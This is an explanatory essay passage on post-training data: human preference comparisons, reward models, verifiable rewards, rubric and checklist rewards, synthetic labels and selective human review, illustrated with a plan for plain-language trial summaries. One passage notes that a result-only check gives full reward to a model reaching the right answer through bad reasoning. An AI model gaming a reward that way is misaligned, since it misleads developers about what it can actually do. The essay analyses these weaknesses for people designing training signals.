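A higher win rate shows that judges prefer the new summaries. To find out whether patients understand them, the builder has to ask patients questions about the trial, such as whether the tablet worked better than the dummy pill. Chan and colleagues tested readers with comprehension questions selected by medical annotators. Readers scored higher with summaries that a model had adapted to the readers' own questions than with expert-written ones, but everyone read the expert-written ones first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The study also found that personalising summaries can introduce false information, so a physician should also count the errors in both sets.

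A reward model trained on preference data for one task can still score poorly on a benchmark for that task. When trained only on the code comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, a reward model got 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark tests only whether the code is correct, whereas their annotators also considered comments and style. The low score may not matter much if the aim is maintainable code.

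They also trained Llama 3.3 70B using a reward model trained on the English part of the data, which raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 62.4% to 87.0%. Using Nvidia's previous reward model in the same experiment raised it to 80.7%, so most of the gain didn't require the new data. A builder of trial summaries needs the same control, with one copy of the model trained on an existing general dataset and another on the new pairs, both compared with the starting model. Without the first copy, the builder can't tell whether spending the $90,000 improved the model more than using a free dataset would have.

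### Tasks that take hours to judge

Developers increasingly want preferences about agents, which are models that work through long tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Two short summaries take minutes to compare, but an expert took over an hour to compare two finished pieces of work in GDPval. Its tasks would take a professional seven hours on average, and some come with more than a dozen reference files. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At an hour each, these would take longer than judging all 3,000 pairs of trial summaries, although experts may save some time by ranking several models' work in one sitting.

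When a grader takes an hour to reach a judgment, it is worth taking a few more minutes to record the reasons, because a developer can act on them more easily than on a win rate. OpenAI's experts explained their choices in detail, and these explanations showed that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

Another approach is to let users judge the finished product. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 comparisons of websites that coding agents had built, and released 6,390 of them with full records of the agents' work. Visitors to Arena's coding site described what they wanted, tried both websites and voted. The researchers removed ties and websites that failed to build, and kept only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes with the results.

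They trained a reward model on 20,160 older comparisons, which remain private. It predicted users' votes 68.2% of the time from the code alone and 70.2% when it also had a recording of another agent clicking through the website. They then trained a website-building model using recordings without the code as the training signal, and its win rate against the base model rose by 6.7 points. Its rate of failed builds was 7.2 points lower than that of a model trained with a reward based only on code.

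In ten minutes, someone can notice that a button doesn't work but probably can't find a security hole or a calculation that goes wrong at the end of the month. This method therefore suits games and shop fronts better than accounting software.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* replaces most of the human work with three judge models that score each record of an agent's steps. Large disagreements between the judges get a further review, and people check only a sample of the resulting pairs. This makes it practical to label long tasks, but the labels have the usual weaknesses of AI feedback.

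### What stays hard

Experts are scarce even when a site gives them something useful. MedArena collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians in about eight months. At that rate, collecting the 9,000 judgments for the trial summaries would take almost four years. When three of SciArena's researchers reviewed 150 votes from the public, they left out 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough.

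Prompts built from trial reports aren't confidential, but many related tasks involve confidential material. Wu and colleagues asked clinicians not to enter protected patient information, and GDPval leaves out work that needs personal data or proprietary software. A dataset built from patients' hospital letters would need either each patient's consent or invented letters, which may lack the abbreviations and contradictions that make real ones hard to summarise.

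Some disagreement will remain after any amount of piloting. For example, some patients want the numbers, while others find them frightening. If the builder forces a single winner, the model learns to serve the larger group. In many cases, it is better to state the reader's preference in the prompt. Prompts that specify "for someone who wants the figures" and "for someone who wants only the main point" can then have different winners, and the judges no longer need to agree on what patients in general prefer.

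The answers will also become outdated. Wang and colleagues used models that were popular in August 2024 and told annotators to skip questions that needed later knowledge. If a newer model never makes the mistake in Answer A, it will learn little from pairs that penalize that mistake, and the data won't include the mistakes it does make. The prompts, instructions and trained judges stay useful for longer. Relabeling 600 pairs a year with fresh answers would take 300 hours and cost $18,000 under the original assumptions, if the same physicians and patients are still willing to do it.

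## When can automatic checks, rubrics or AI judges replace human comparisons?

The cheaper alternatives to human comparisons differ in how much human judgment they still need. Some pairs can be labeled with a single line of code. A rubric requires someone to specify in advance what a good answer contains, and AI labels require people to check whether the judge is reliable.

### Pairs and rewards from a rule

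In maths, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without asking anybody which is better. Pairs built around a condition, like the nut-free cake recipe, also need no judge if a program can check the condition. Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lowercase only:

> Chosen: below a few hundred metres the sea is cold and dark, and most of it is deeper than any diver can go.

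> Rejected: Below a few hundred metres the sea is cold and dark. Very few people have seen the bottom.

A program that looks for capital letters can label this pair at almost no cost. It can't determine which answer describes the ocean better, so the pair teaches the model little beyond following the instruction. Lambert says that in such narrow areas, pairs built with rules can still work better than pairs that someone judged for general quality.

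Training with verifiable rewards doesn't require stored preference pairs. The model writes, say, 16 answers to a maths problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each reward with the average for the group. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the right answers more likely. In effect, one prompt has produced 4 × 12 = 48 comparisons of a right answer with a wrong one. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

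The program checks only the result, so a model that reaches the right number through bad reasoning earns the full reward, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out. The survey describes work that adds written criteria to penalise such reasoning, and other work in which combining automatic checks with written criteria did better than either alone.

### Where do checkable tasks come from?

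Running an automatic check is easy, but someone first has to build a task that can be checked. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, argues that this is why open post-training lags behind. Hall works at Open Athena, which trains open models. Pretraining uses documents that people had already put on the web for other reasons, whereas post-training needs tasks, which aren't preserved once someone has done them. An accountant who closes a company's books leaves a spreadsheet behind, but not the half-finished records, the manager's request or any test of whether the work was good.

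Hall says that to make such work repeatable, a developer has to preserve a world (the state of things when the work starts), an intent (what someone wanted) and the tools for the job. Reinforcement learning also needs a grader to assess how well the result meets the intent.

Software is the main exception, because programmers save old versions of their code, describe bugs in writing and write automatic tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into tasks. It took pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that fixed a reported issue, changed the tests and made at least one failing test pass. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) automated a similar process for 20 programming languages.

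| Stage | SWE-bench | SWE-rebench V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | About 90,000 | 29,511,758 |
| Linked to an issue and with tests | 11,407 | 805,598 |
| From projects that pass a quality filter | Chosen at the start | 583,809 |
| Software runs, and the fix makes a failing test pass | 2,294 | 41,349 |
| Description looks clear, and results are stable | No such filter | 32,079 |

SWE-bench kept about one in 40 pull requests, and many of the resulting tasks were still faulty. Hall recounts that OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. The developers flagged more than two-thirds for removal, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

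OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark still contained many flawed tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, a sixth of the whole set. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so using them as a training reward would penalize a correct fix that gave the function another name.

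Badertdinov and colleagues show that tasks can nevertheless be produced cheaply. An AI agent tried to install 21,692 projects, at a cost of about $1,900 in model fees, and succeeded with roughly a fifth of them. Building the software for the candidate tasks took another 26,400 hours of computing. No person checked the tasks individually. Judge models removed those with unclear descriptions, but the various judges and prompts the researchers tested against human labels were only 57–69% accurate. By my calculation from the reported figures, always giving the more common answer would have scored about 62%. The researchers didn't train a model on the tasks, so the effect of the remaining flaws on training is unknown.

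Software now has a shared pool of 32,079 tasks that are free to download, because programmers had already written millions of tests for their own purposes. Lawyers, nurses and accountants haven't written such tests, and Hall's argument seems right for their work.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A plain-language trial summary has no test to pass, but a physician can list what it should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used lists of this kind to train a model on medical and scientific questions. A language model read each question with a reference answer and wrote a rubric, labeling each criterion by importance. A judge model then checked every new answer against each criterion. The reward was the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

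$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

$w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. With a single criterion, such as a correct final number, this is a verifiable reward.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm. Suppose one model's response works through the formula and recommends all 780 units, while another's says only that he should get about 150 because a faster correction would be risky.

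| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with arithmetic | Safe dose, in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's measurements | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
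| **Reward** | | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer wins narrowly, although any physician comparing the two would choose the other. Gunjal and colleagues also found fixed weights brittle. They got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10.

### What do expert-written criteria add?

HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 health conversations, shows how much work expert rubrics take. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it. Gunjal and colleagues report 48,000 clinician-written criteria, which is almost ten per conversation and over 180 per physician.

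They used 3,500 of its prompts to train Qwen2.5-7B with different signals, then tested the results on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Clinician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

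The clinicians' criteria did no better than criteria a model derived from a good answer, but rubrics the model wrote without such an answer were clearly worse. A developer may therefore be able to pay an expert for one reference answer instead of ten criteria.

HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics, which favours rubric training. But in a separate experiment, rubric training also beat the plain judge's score by a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. None of the baselines learned from human comparisons, so the study doesn't show that rubrics can replace such comparisons.

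*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) offers a closer test, with reward models among its baselines. The researchers took 130,000 requests from WildChat and had small models answer them. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into yes-or-no questions. The same model then scored two new answers on each question, with help from small programs for questions that code could check. The answer with the higher total became the chosen one in a preference pair for DPO, so the method still used preference pairs but didn't need people to label them.

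| Source of the labels | FollowBench (all constraints met) | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

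The title slightly overstates the results. Checklists were best on FollowBench and InFoBench, which test whether a model obeys detailed instructions, but the Skywork reward model did better on both chat benchmarks. The comparison with the plain judge is more convincing, because the same model did the judging in both cases. Using that model without checklists had mostly done harm, and adding them made it useful. Scoring with checklists took a lot of computing, though, about four days on eight high-end processors.

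*Autorubric* (2026) used expert-written criteria, about seven for each of 402 prompts. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average rubric score from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, after which the score fell. Style and format improved most, but the model still failed some factual criteria. Gains on a separate instruction-following test were too small to rule out chance.

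### Human and AI labels for the same money

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared what a fixed budget buys in human and synthetic preference data. They priced a human-labeled pair at $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier project. A fully synthetic pair cost about one cent for general requests and two cents for summaries. For general requests, $100 therefore buys 76 human pairs or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model wrote the synthetic requests and answers, and Qwen3 32B chose between the answers by a majority of 32 votes.

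The researchers trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first by imitating the chosen answers and then with DPO. On general requests, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rate levelled off or, for Olmo 3, dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% as the budget rose to $1,000. Human pairs from HelpSteer3 helped little at those budgets. With 10,000 human pairs, which cost $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not.

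For summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached at most 59% with the human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 study, but 72% with synthetic data. Training Qwen on a few hundred human pairs cut its win rate from 41% to about 20%.

This is good evidence about which dataset to buy on a small budget, but weaker evidence about human judgment, because the two kinds of data differed in who wrote the answers as well as who labeled them. The human-labeled summaries came from Reddit users and models from 2020, and the trained models first had to imitate them. A fairer test would have people and a judge model label the same pairs. The price per pair also matters. At the $30 in the trial-summary plan, $13,000 would buy only 433 pairs, although those pairs would also reflect knowledge that crowdworkers lack.

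An AI judge also decided the win rates. It agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but the annotators were two of the researchers, and they checked only 50 comparisons per task.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between two sources of preference pairs, spending 95–99% of it on human pairs. The mixture almost always did worse than the better source alone, but the split did not take into account which pairs needed human judgment.

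*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) selects which pairs people check. A language model first labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The system keeps labels that the reward model's scores strongly support and reverses those they strongly contradict. People check pairs from in between, where mistakes are common, and their corrections help train the next reward model. On HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summary comparisons, this matched full human labeling with 6–7% of the human work. At that rate, people would judge about 195 of 3,000 pairs of trial summaries.

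The saving depends on the first model having a rough understanding of the task. If the language model and the reward model share a mistake, such as scoring cheerful summaries of failed trials too highly, the pair looks easy and nobody reviews it. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the easy pairs to catch such mistakes, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data. A developer in a specialised field should probably check far more.

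AI judges can also fail on cases that look easy. In the checklist study, a judge without a checklist gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese. Asking a model to write its own criteria doesn't always help. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model's average accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% when it judged with rubrics it had written itself.

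### Which work still needs human comparisons?

The case for comparisons is strongest where experts can recognise good work more easily than they can define it. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as answering the arguments in an opponent's brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either compared the answers in pairs or scored them with a rubric written by legal experts.

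The lawyers picked the better answer 66.9% of the time when they compared answers, but their rubric scores favoured it only 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Comparing was also faster, typically taking 1.9 minutes, versus 4.7 for scoring with the rubric. The lawyers gave better and worse answers the same mark on about three-quarters of the criteria, so the rubrics missed much of the difference between them.

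But the better answers were usually longer. When the researchers reversed the lengths in 300 comparisons, they estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Removing that share from the overall result would leave an accuracy of about 56%, close to that of the rubrics. Long answers may have won because they were more thorough, so this estimate could overstate the effect of length. The study also tested only judging and did not train models on the judgments.

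Supporters of rubrics can reply that a comparison gives a developer little to act on. It reduces every consideration to one verdict, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, whereas a rubric shows which criteria an answer failed. A rubric can also be reused on answers from later models, since it isn't tied to the two answers being compared.

Rubrics and human comparisons can also be used together. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), general rubrics written by people were little better than chance at predicting which research report readers would prefer. A model trained on human comparisons to write a new rubric for each request was right about 65% of the time. This method still needs human comparisons, but each one can influence the scoring of many later reports.

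Human comparisons add little to correctness when a reliable test can check a maths answer or a piece of code, but they can still teach a model to write code that people find easy to maintain. A rubric works well for medical facts if an expert supplies the criteria or a reference answer. In the trial summaries, a rubric could replace much of the physician's check for missing side effects and false claims, but patients would still have to say which version they understand better. Human comparisons are needed most for jokes, fiction, role-play and tone, because few people can list in advance what will please them, and judge models have done badly on creative writing.

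A developer who trains without human comparisons still needs some to test the substitute. Fifty comparisons are too few, because an AI judge that agrees with people on 70% of them could have a true agreement rate anywhere from 57% to 83%.
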